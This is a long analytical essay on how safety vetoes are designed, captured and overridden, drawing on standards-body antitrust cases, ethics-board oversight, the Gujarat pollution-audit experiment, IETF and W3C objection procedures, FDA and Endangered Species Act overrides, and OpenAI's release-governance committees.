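According to Justice Blackmun's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), McDonnell & Miller officials next met T. R. Hardin, chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. One of those officials, John James, was both a company vice president and the subcommittee's vice chairman. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.

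Another McDonnell & Miller vice president signed the letter. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such letters to the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, so this one went to Hardin, who had helped write it. He treated his reply as "unofficial", which let him write it without consulting the other members.

ASME sent the reply on its stationery in April 1971, signed by an employee who had not checked it. According to the reply, a time delay left "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was misleading, because a delay does no harm if the device is mounted high enough to cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to inform customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

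Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the original reply and added a warning suggested by James, who was by then chairman of the subcommittee. After the Wall Street Journal reported Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped to write the inquiry. His part became public the next year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

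Hydrolevel sued under the antitrust laws, and before the trial it sold for salvage value everything it owned except the lawsuit. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000, and Hardin's employer, the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, settled for $75,000. The trial court ordered ASME to pay about $7.5 million, but an appeals court found the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability six to three, and ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

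Five justices based this on a rule called apparent authority. If an organisation lets people appear to speak for it, it is liable for what they do in its name, even if it gained nothing and never approved. ASME argued that it should be liable only for acts that it had ratified or that its agents had meant to benefit it. The majority replied that under a ratification rule, ASME would benefit from knowing as little as possible about its committees.

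Justice Powell, dissenting, wrote that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone and might stop answering them to protect itself. But ASME had responded to the affair by publishing its answers, and in a few cases the resulting review turned up technical mistakes, which it corrected. The Court noted that nobody in this case was challenging a good-faith interpretation supported by reasonable safety evidence, so an honest veto holder has less to fear from the ruling than Powell suggested.

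### The packed meeting

In the second case, a company used a veto against its competitor without holding any office. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments write into law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and in 1978 it asked the NFPA to add its product to the code. An NFPA panel agreed in December 1979, but members still had to confirm the decision at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

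Allied Tube & Conduit, which sold steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members just before the meeting and outvote the supporters of plastic. Allied alone paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees and sales agents, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 and won by 394 votes to 390, according to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a case summary for law students. They recruited 230 people in total, according to a second summary, Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. If all of the recruits voted as planned, they cast 58% of the votes against plastic conduit.

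Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board and lost, because the steel companies had got around the association's rules without breaking them. It then sued Allied. The jury found that packing the meeting had "subverted" the NFPA's process and restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million, according to Judge Lumbard of the appeals court. Successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses, so trebling would have brought the total to $11.4 million.

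The trial judge threw out the verdict. American law protects companies that lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. He reasoned that the NFPA was much like a legislature because so many governments copied its code. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission urged the appeals court to reverse him, since the protection covers petitions to the government and the NFPA was a private body. The appeals court reversed him, and in June 1988 the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two.

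Under the resulting rule, companies with a financial stake can't claim the protection for lobbying when they conspire to influence a private standards body and that body's decision directly causes the harm. They may still argue their case, and the two agencies think presenting accurate evidence about a competitor's safety problems would generally be lawful. Allied paid for votes when it could have sent engineers to explain why plastic conduit was dangerous.

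ASME and the NFPA both erred on the side of refusal, so an official watching for lax safety committees would have noticed nothing wrong at either. Anyone evaluating a safety veto should therefore ask who profits from a refusal as well as from an approval.

### A device that did not exist

Commercial ethics boards are open to the opposite kind of capture, because the sponsor of a study chooses the board and pays its fee. In 2008 and 2009, undercover GAO investigators tested how carefully these boards reviewed studies. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how they invented a medical device company whose only office was a mailbox. Its supposed product, a device to help women heal after surgery, resembled several examples that the FDA classes as "significant risk". The investigators forged a researcher's CV and medical licence and sent a deliberately vague study plan to three commercial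 boards.

The first board asked for small changes, such as a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, and approved the study unanimously. In its minutes, the board described the study as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device, and nobody there checked the agency's public database. The board also never asked to see the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

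The other two boards asked detailed questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer, so the investigators withdrew. One board wanted the results of the animal tests, and the other the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. An employee of one later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three questioned the forged CV or licence.

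The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans to add a clinic to a trial involving surgery, and five others asked about its services. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake company. Three employees handled about 600 such filings a month, and officials told the GAO that further checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

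The test shows that a board can follow its procedures, keep minutes and vote properly while relying entirely on what the sponsor tells it. One approval from three boards doesn't give a reliable failure rate, especially since the investigators had picked boards whose initial paperwork was light. It's also unclear whether the fee caused the mistake, because ordinary carelessness would have looked the same.

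ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company that had reviewed experimental drugs for major manufacturers. Coast admitted that it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions". The FDA sent it a warning letter in April 2009, and Coast agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies. The same month, Coast announced that it would close once other boards took over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

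### Speed and private equity

Independent boards, which have no tie to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, kept growing after Coast closed. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that they reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards. The last part of the rise may be exaggerated, since the pandemic had restricted research at universities and hospitals. Not all independent boards are run for profit, but private equity firms, which buy companies to resell at a profit, have bought and merged many of them. By 2021, two private equity-backed groups, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the investigational drug research that went to independent boards, or roughly 44% of all such research.

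Three experts told the GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do it quickly, to satisfy a client. A board's owner may have other conflicts of interest. It may sell sponsors advice on designing their trials, and its investors may own shares in companies whose products the board reviews.

The boards' defenders answer that a board can be fast because it is better organised. Independent boards often pay their members and may meet several times a week, while university boards rely mostly on volunteers with other jobs. In the GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to reach a final decision, and two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Some university boards spend part of that time improving a study's design, which may not make participants any safer. One expert described the staff of investor-owned boards as well trained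 and well resourced.

Some evidence supports this defence. Two of the three boards in the undercover test were commercial and still found serious faults, while a university board missed the lung danger in the fatal Johns Hopkins asthma study. In the VA study, months of local review rarely changed anything except the wording of forms. Universities have a financial conflict of interest too, because they want the grants that approved studies bring in.

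Nobody can say which kind of board protects people better, because neither federal agency overseeing them had assessed whether any board's reviews were effective, according to the GAO. The FDA inspected an average of 133 of the roughly 2,300 boards a year and the other agency aimed for three or four routine inspections, so the average board could expect a visit about once every 17 years. A lenient board therefore has a good chance of pleasing its clients without getting caught. Rare inspections don't prove that boards are lenient, but they are a reason to check the boards more often.

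### Balance, recusal, terms and lawsuits

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American standards bodies, requires them to seek a balance of interests on their voting committees. Its usual test for a safety standard is that no single interest group holds more than a third of the seats. On a committee of 12 where a standard needs eight votes, four manufacturers can't block it by themselves, but they can with one ally.

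A balance rule might have missed the conspirators at ASME. James worked for a manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, and Hardin for an insurer, so they would have counted as separate interests. But the conglomerate ITT controlled the insurer, and within the year it bought McDonnell & Miller too. Common ownership can undo an apparent balance of interests. At the NFPA, a panel drawn from across the electrical industry approved the plastic conduit, but anyone who had paid to join could vote on the final decision, so a balance rule has to cover the final voters too.

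Disclosure and recusal are easier to arrange. Members declare their interests and leave the room when a conflict comes up. ASME could have required Hardin to declare his meeting with McDonnell & Miller, but he might have hidden it. The GAO cites a 2015 survey that asked members of academic ethics boards about their ties to industry. Among those who said they had a conflict, 20% did not always disclose it, down from 45% in a 2005 survey, and 25% had voted on a study in which they had a conflict. Self-reporting has improved but still needs checking. One of the 11 boards in the GAO's sample looks up its doctors in a public register of payments from drug and device companies, and other boards could easily do the same.

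Recusal also can't solve a conflict that everyone in an organisation shares. If a committee's whole budget depends on sponsors' fees, no member is free of the conflict and able to take over. Some independent boards deal with this by forbidding their members to own shares in the company and keeping sales staff out of meetings. Some university boards bar the official in charge of attracting research money. Experts told the GAO there was little evidence that such practices improve decisions, though they are easy enough to adopt that they are worth having anyway.

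A protected term lets a veto holder refuse without fear of dismissal. If the term is long and can't be renewed, the holder also doesn't have to please anyone to keep the job. But a protected term protects a captured holder just as well, and it doesn't reduce the influence of a possible later job in the industry. A sensible version would allow removal for hiding a conflict of interest or neglecting the work, but not for an unpopular decision. Someone other than the product's owner would decide which reason applied. None of the cases above tests protected terms directly, so the argument for them is based only on incentives.

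Antitrust liability gives an organisation a strong reason to supervise its committees, and ASME started publishing its answers because of the Hydrolevel affair. Publication would have helped in 1971, when Hydrolevel did not know that the damaging letter existed. But the courts are slow. The Supreme Court ruled 11 years after Hardin's reply, long after Hydrolevel had sold its business. The threat of a lawsuit also applies only to vetoes, since a competitor has no antitrust claim when a committee approves something dangerous. It matters most for bodies that judge several companies' products, and much less for a committee that can stop only its own employer's products.

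### Changing who pays: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying reviewers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditors held no veto, but the regulator could fine or close a plant whose audit showed a violation. The state already had several conventional safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for a false report.

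The factories, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees (around $800 at the time). Plants reported paying only about 24,000 on average, so an auditor who took every sample would usually have lost money.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test different terms at 473 plants over two years, with about half chosen at random for the new system.

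| | Existing system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Independent repeat measurements | Not routine | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In year two, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits took the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, many of them just below it, where the reading would attract little attention. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest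 penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new terms. This suggests that veto holders' terms of employment can matter more than finding unusually honest people.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who earned a higher fee but didn't fear repeat measurements could still take a bribe. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would fail if the fee were too low to pay for the work. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further in the second year.

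Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. The regulator's new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a statement from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator acted on the recommendation for a predetermined fee. In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national audit rules that provide for random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique in Law and Other Things, warns that the rules leave gaps in transparency and in the division of authority. A permanent scheme run by officials may not do as well as the experiment, which lasted two years and was run by researchers.

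Applying the method to ethics boards would mean charging every sponsor a standard fee, paying it into a common fund and assigning the board at random. A second board could then review a sample of the same studies. The repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy. An engineer can take another reading from the same chimney ten days later, but two careful boards may honestly disagree about whether a new device is safe. A bonus for agreeing with the second board could teach reviewers to guess what others will think, so paying reviewers a flat fee would be safer here.

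Random assignment also requires enough reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but two groups dominate independent ethics review. There are also few qualified evaluators of AI models, and developers often pay the ones who evaluate their own. Even with a small pool, paying evaluators a flat fee from a common fund would stop a developer from punishing a critical evaluator by giving the next contract to someone else.

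## Rules for overriding and appealing a veto

Even a veto holder with good pay and a secure job will make mistakes, so the veto's designers have to decide who, if anyone, can overrule a refusal. This is hard because the people most eager to overrule a refusal are often the ones the veto is meant to check.

An appeal can be narrower than an override, limited to whether the veto holder stayed within the permitted grounds. If the appeal succeeds, the question may go back to the holder for a new decision. The main rules differ in who can overrule the veto.

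| Who can overrule the holder | What the rule guards against | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Pressure from whoever wants the action to proceed | Paralysis and mission creep, since no one can correct a wrongful block |
| A supermajority of colleagues | One member's mistake or grudge | Deference to a colleague whose support they may need later |
| A superior who must publish reasons | Paralysis, since one person can decide quickly | Capture through political or commercial pressure |
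| A court | Use of the veto outside its grounds | Long delays, and judges deciding scientific questions |
| A legislature | Grounds that have gone out of date | Exceptions for whoever has the most influence |

American ethics boards follow the first rule, since nobody may overturn their refusals. Congress used the last rule when it stopped the FDA from banning saccharin. The duty to publish reasons matters most when a superior holds the override, because the superior could otherwise overrule a safety objection in a private meeting, as managers did the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986.

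### The DISCUSS position

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for sending email. Volunteer working groups draft each document and send it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a panel of about 15 area directors who each oversee a field such as routing or security. Any director can block a document by entering a position called DISCUSS. The current procedure, which the IESG (2025) published as a formal statement, has up to five steps.

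1. The directors vote. A standard needs at least one "Yes", and two-thirds of the directors who have not recused themselves must vote "Yes" or "No Objection". It also needs to have no DISCUSS against it. A director who says nothing doesn't count toward the two-thirds.
2. A director who enters a DISCUSS must post the reasons at the same time. Guidance from the IETF tells directors to make them "clear and actionable", and preferably to suggest a fix.
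3. The authors revise the document or argue back. The director lifts the block when satisfied, or can switch to "Abstain", which records opposition without blocking anything.
4. If the document returns to a second meeting with only one DISCUSS, and no other director has supported it in writing, the document passes as long as it has enough other votes.
5. If the panel is still deadlocked, its chair can call an alternate ballot. Every director must read the document and vote yes or no. The document passes if two-thirds of the directors who have not recused themselves vote yes and no more than two vote no.

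The last condition can require more than a two-thirds majority. Two-thirds of 15 directors is ten, but if all 15 vote, the limit of two "no" votes means that 13 have to vote yes. Three directors can therefore keep a block in place against the other 12, although it takes only one to start it.

The IESG also publishes lists of proper and improper reasons for a DISCUSS, which *DISCUSS Criteria* (Nottingham, 2023) reproduces in full. Some of the proper reasons concern safety in a broad sense, such as serious security holes or a design that would congest the internet. But a director may also block a document because it is ambiguous, omits a necessary reference, contains formatting errors or skipped a procedural step. Because a DISCUSS covers much more than safety, anyone adapting it for a safety veto should copy the procedure but write a shorter list of reasons.

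The improper reasons are more useful to copy. A director may not block a document over style, or because they prefer a different design when both would work. They may not paste in an outsider's criticism that they can't defend themselves, or raise new complaints about unchanged text they have already reviewed. The list also forbids an "IOU" DISCUSS, in which the director says that something seems wrong and promises to explain later. That director can instead ask once for more time to read. This nearly closes the loophole that Kelsey used against thalidomide, since a director can't keep delaying a document while looking for an objection.

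The people bound by the lists also write them, which is a weakness. Nottingham republished the text to propose that the wider IETF community control it.

### How often directors use it, and for how long

Directors have used this veto heavily. *DISCUSS percentage question* (Carpenter, 2015) relays a count by Carpenter's colleague Bill Fenner of the standards and best-practice documents approved in the year to July 2005. Of 211 documents, 149 (71%) had drawn at least one DISCUSS. The directors could have reached that rate without being especially strict, because if 15 people object independently, each has to object to only about 8% of documents.

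The FDA held 8.9% of first applications in 2013. This is a rough comparison because a DISCUSS is often a request for a repair, and all 149 of these documents eventually passed. Fenner's count also leaves out any document that a DISCUSS permanently blocked.

The delays vary widely. A copy of the IETF's *IESG discuss positions* from June 2026 lists 20 draft documents under a DISCUSS. Directors had been blocking ten of them for more than 30 days, and the oldest block had lasted 135 days. A list of open cases exaggerates the typical delay, because a block that lasts four months is much more likely to appear on it than one that lasts four days. The directors were responsible for only part of the wait, since five of the ten slow documents needed a revision from their authors and the other five were waiting for a director to follow up.

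Two or more directors were blocking 15 of the 20 drafts, including eight of the ten slow ones, so the rule that lets a document past a lone objector could have helped at most two of the slow ones. Judging by this small sample, most long delays come from objections that several directors share or from authors who have not finished the work.

It is harder to say how many of the objections were worth the delay. The IETF's *Balancing the Process* (2013) reports that at least 90% of documents changed during final review. It describes this as painful, but considers the vast majority of the changes necessary. This is an insider's opinion, though the insider also wanted the process to change. In *Qualitative Analysis of IETF and IESG trends* (2008), a less contented participant complained that directors who could not persuade a working group seemed to use the threat of a DISCUSS to get their way.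 If so, counts of DISCUSS positions understate the veto's influence, because authors who give in early never receive one.

Overrides are rare. The IETF lists one use of any special procedure since 2015, in November 2017, when the rule about lone objections released a document. By that list, the chair has not called an alternate ballot since 2015. Perhaps the threat of a ballot is enough to make objecting directors give up. But a ballot also takes a lot of work. Directors already review 200 to 400 pages every two weeks, according to the IESG's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022), and an alternate ballot would make all of them read a document that many had been content to leave to a colleague.

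### An appeal over example.com

In 2008 an IETF director blocked a revision of the basic email standard because its examples used real domain names instead of names reserved for the purpose, such as example.com. The editor, John Klensin, replied that the old examples had caused no known trouble in 25 years and that no rule required the reserved names. The director answered that he would wait for "a revised document or an appeal". Klensin appealed. *Appeal against IESG blocking DISCUSS on draft-klensin-rfc2821bis* (Klensin, 2008) argues that the objection was a matter of style, which the published list excluded as grounds for blocking, and points out that the IESG had not used its override.

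The IESG's *Response to appeal from John Klensin dated 13-Jun-2008* (2008) came 24 days after the appeal. It let the document proceed and credited the public debate with helping the directors agree. But the IESG held unanimously that the objecting director had acted within his authority. Several directors thought the choice of domain names was a technical question, so the IESG declined to say that he had broken the rule against objections to style.

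Klensin got his document approved, but he didn't get a ruling that would stop the next director from raising the same kind of objection. The appeal had gone first to the panel on which the objector sat, and the objector's colleagues had an interest in protecting their own power to object. An outside reader would have found it easier to say that an example address in an email manual is a matter of style. For a safety veto, it makes sense to let colleagues with technical knowledge decide whether the danger is real, and to let someone outside the panel decide whether the reason for the veto was a permitted one.

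### The W3C's council

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages and browsers, gives objectors less power. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal objection, and under the process that W3C (2023) adopted, a document can't advance to its next stage until the objection is settled. Staff first try to find a compromise. If they fail, a council, rather than the objector, decides whether to uphold or overrule the objection.

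The council combines two elected boards with the chief executive. W3C (2023) chose this design over leaving decisions to staff, who might favour funders, or to a vote of all members, which would turn every objection into a political campaign. It also decided against limiting objections to breaches of procedure, because most objections mix procedure with technical content.

Council members try to agree unanimously. If they can't, a simple majority decides, and two members with the same affiliation who vote the same way count as one vote. That rule would limit a company that tried to win by adding voters, as the steel companies did at the NFPA. The council must explain its decision in a written report that includes any minority opinion and should address each of the objector's arguments. If the original decision was public, the report must be public too. If the council takes longer than 45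 days, its chair has to tell the member organisations why, but the delay doesn't settle the case for either side.

Members can in turn appeal a council's decision. Under the 2023 rules, if 5% of member representatives support an appeal within a week of its announcement, it goes to a vote of all representatives, and the decision is overturned if more vote to reject it than to approve it. In *Proposed W3C Process 2025*, Jia (2025) announced a revision that raised the thresholds for appeals with a low turnout, which makes it harder for a small, determined group to overturn a council's decision.

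The IETF and the W3C also place the burden of persuasion on different people. At the IETF, the authors have to satisfy the director who objected. Under W3C guidance, the objector must convince the council, and vague claims such as "this is bad for privacy" are not enough. This protects the web's engineers from having to deal with many weak objections. It would be a poor rule for a safety veto over a new product, because the company has the product and test results and the objector may have neither.

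Of the ten formal councils that W3C lists, one upheld the objection and five overruled it. In three cases, every potential member who did not step aside accepted the staff's recommendation without full deliberations, and in the remaining case the council handed the decision to the chief executive. These figures understate how often objections succeed, because many successful ones never reach a council. For example, Google was one of three companies that objected to the plans of a group working on video captions, and it withdrew its objection after agreeing on a solution with the group, according to W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023).

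Formal objections also cover more than safety. In February 2026, someone objected that a draft standard for digital identity documents relied on another standard that people must pay to read. W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objection to the use of Normative References* (2026) agreed that this was a problem. But the council unanimously overruled the objection that June, because removing the reference would have excluded government-issued credentials that already depend on it. It also suggested stricter rules for future exceptions. The objector lost after about four months, but received written reasons and gained some influence on the next case.

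### Plan B and the health secretary

A superior can decide faster than a council, and the FDA's dispute over the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step shows another possible result. In 2011, women aged 17 and over could buy the pill without a prescription, and its maker asked the FDA to remove the age limit. FDA staff concluded that the pill was safe and that adolescents could use it correctly without a doctor. The agency's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed and was ready to approve the change.

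On 7 December 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, to reject a company's application to sell the morning-after pill Plan B One-Step to girls under 17 without a prescription. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug approval before. Sebelius wrote that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11, and that the company had not shown that girls so young could understand the label. President Obama, who faced an election the following year, said that he supported the decision but had not been involved in it.

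On paper, her reason was a safety ground. Like Kelsey, she objected that evidence was missing, and she named the evidence. But in April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, ruled in *Tummino v. Hamburg* that the secretary's decision was "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". Very few 11-year-olds would buy the pill, and the FDA had not demanded such evidence for other non-prescription drugs. He gave the agency 30 days to lift the restrictions. The government appealed, offered a version for buyers aged 15 and over, and then dropped its appeal. In June 2013 the FDA approved Plan B One-Step for sale without a prescription to all ages.

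Sebelius imposed a veto after the safety reviewers had said yes. She could do this because the law gives the FDA's powers to the secretary, who delegates them to the commissioner. Rules that let a superior "review" a safety decision should therefore specify whether the superior may lift a veto, impose one, or both. For instance, a charter could let a chief executive lift a committee's hold but not block a product in the committee's name for other reasons.

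Her published reasons did not prevent the decision, but the judge could test them by comparing her demand with how the agency treated other drugs, much as the WTO's Appellate Body compared the EU's rules on hormones for cattle with its rules for pigs. The court process was slow. The block lasted 18 months, and campaigners had first petitioned the FDA over emergency contraception in 2001. A company with one product might not survive that long, and a court can do little for the people who needed the product in the meantime.

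### The Endangered Species Committee

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 has an override with unusually demanding conditions, though the veto it applies to protects wildlife. The Act forbids federal agencies to carry out projects likely to jeopardise a listed species. In 1978 the Supreme Court enforced this against the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. The Court said that Congress had meant to save species "whatever the cost". Congress responded that year by creating the override, a committee that could grant exemptions.

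Six of its seven votes belong to senior federal officials: the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the heads of the environmental and ocean agencies, and the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The seventh belongs to the affected state or states. An exemption needs five votes, and the committee must find that

- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative,
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would protect the species, and it is in the public interest,
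- it matters to a whole region or the nation, and
- nobody has made commitments that would rule out the alternatives in advance.

The committee must also require measures to reduce the damage. The fourth test is worth copying because without it, an applicant who has already spent the money can argue that the project is too expensive to stop.

The committee decided only three cases in its first 47 years. In 1979 it allowed a dam in Wyoming, on conditions that protected whooping cranes downstream. The same day it unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, partly because the dam's benefits would not have covered even the cost of finishing it. Congress then exempted Tellico anyway in a spending bill, and the dam opened. (The fish survived in other rivers and came off the endangered list in 2022.)

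In the third case, the committee voted five to two in 1992 to allow 13 of 44 timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately pressed members for their votes. In 1993, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the ban on private lobbying of the committee covered the president and his staff. It ordered an inquiry, but the government abandoned its exemption request before the inquiry took place. Only the other exemption, for the Wyoming dam, lasted.

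Agencies can usually change a project enough to protect the species, and the tests probably discouraged weak applications, so this rare use doesn't prove that the act caused paralysis. But in January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least every three months to consider any applications, and in March 2026 it exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico.

That exemption rested on a finding by the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that it was necessary for national security, rather than on the four tests. Under the law, the committee "shall grant" an exemption after such a finding, so one official's finding substituted for five votes, a comparison of alternatives and a public interest test. National security may sometimes justify an exception, but people who want to proceed will try a charter's emergency clause first. The clause should therefore require its own evidence,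 a second signature and an expiry date.

### One vote to pause, three to continue

A committee also needs a rule for how many of its members must object to veto a case. Suppose five members judge each case independently, and each objects to 10% of safe cases and 60% of dangerous ones.

If one objection is enough to block, a safe case gets through only when all five approve, which happens with probability 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. The committee therefore blocks 41% of safe cases. If three members must object, the share of safe cases blocked is

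10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five members object. The same calculation for real dangers shows that a rule requiring one objection catches 99% of them, while a rule requiring a majority catches only 68%. However, the one-objection rule leads to paralysis.

A two-stage rule can avoid most of this trade-off. Any one member can order a short pause, after which the action goes ahead unless three members vote to continue the hold. Continuing the hold should need more votes because it costs far more than a short pause. In the earlier example, where an accident cost $1 billion, a full block was worthwhile only if the risk was above 2%. A pause that cost $1 million would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, provided it was certain to reveal the danger.

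The second stage works only if the members learn something during the pause. If new tests raise each member's chance of spotting a real danger from 60% to 90%, a majority catches 99% of the dangers that reach it. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier one for reviewers in series, with one case in ten unsafe and each pause costing $1 million. Members cast new votes after the pause and still wrongly object to 10% of safe cases.

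| Rule | Safe cases blocked | Dangers caught | Average value per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks | 41% | 99% | $9.6 million |
| Two objections block | 8.1% | 91% | $7.8 million |
| Three objections block | 0.9% | 68% | −$13.9 million |
| One pauses, three continue, no new evidence | 0.4% | 68% | −$15.0 million |
| One pauses, three continue, better evidence | 0.4% | 98% | $15.6 million |

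The two-stage rule does much better than any single vote when the evidence is good. Otherwise it does slightly worse than a simple majority, because the committee accepts a delay and then makes the same mistakes. On these figures, the two-stage rule beats letting one member block permanently only if the evidence raises each member's detection rate to at least about 79%. A member who orders a pause should therefore have to name a test that can finish in time. If no such test exists and an accident would be very harmful, the committee is better off requiring fewer votes to continue the pause.

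Like the earlier table, this one assumes that members judge independently, which overstates how well any rule that depends on a single objector works. At the IETF, "No Objection" can mean that a director trusts a colleague and has not read the document closely. If all five members relied on the same reader, a rule requiring only one objection would catch 60% of dangers, not 99%. Asking each member to record a view before the discussion would help keep their judgments independent.

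Members may also object more freely once an objection only pauses a case. If each wrongly objected to 20% of safe cases instead of 10%, the committee would pause 67% of them. That might be tolerable if each pause lasted a few days, but not if it lasted a month.

The IETF's alternate ballot also lets one director block and three sustain the block, but its chair has to call the vote and has no deadline for doing so. In a two-stage rule, the vote should happen automatically on a fixed date. The rule should also say how to count absent members, because three votes out of five are harder to get when two members are away, and whoever wants the release may also set the date. A member who loses the vote should need new evidence to order another pause. Otherwise, five members taking turns could stop a product indefinitely.

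## Safety committees inside AI companies

Like the FDA and the IETF, the largest AI companies have safety vetoes with named holders, written grounds and, in some cases, a way to overrule them. The companies' vetoes have a much shorter track record, and most of their committees' decisions are confidential. OpenAI's arrangement is the best documented, because two states made the company commit to it in writing and the committee's chair later testified about it in court.

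### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Three groups at OpenAI have a say in the release of a frontier model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different departments, studies the test results and advises management. Management, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, can stop a release that management has approved.

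Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test new frontier models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The framework covers only "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that greatly increases an existing risk of such harm is rated "High" and needs adequate safeguards before release. One that creates an unprecedented kind of threat is rated "Critical" and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

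Staff send the advisory group one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose conditions, but it should keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That wording favours something like a partial hold, where a model with strong hacking skills is offered only to vetted customers.

The group has no veto. Management can decide without it, and under the framework the group can't "filibuster". Management also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair. These rules guard against paralysis, since a slow or stubborn adviser can't delay a launch, but they don't protect against a chief executive who has made up his mind.

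Management can rewrite the framework too, after hearing the advisory group's recommendation. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described a rule that the company could release only models whose risk scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Two months later, the new framework replaced that score with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, which OpenAI said other policies would cover. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the change, found the new structure more sensible but pointed out that it hardly specifies how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

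### What California and Delaware secured

The committee's power no longer depends on that framework. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object to the change in return for a list of commitments.

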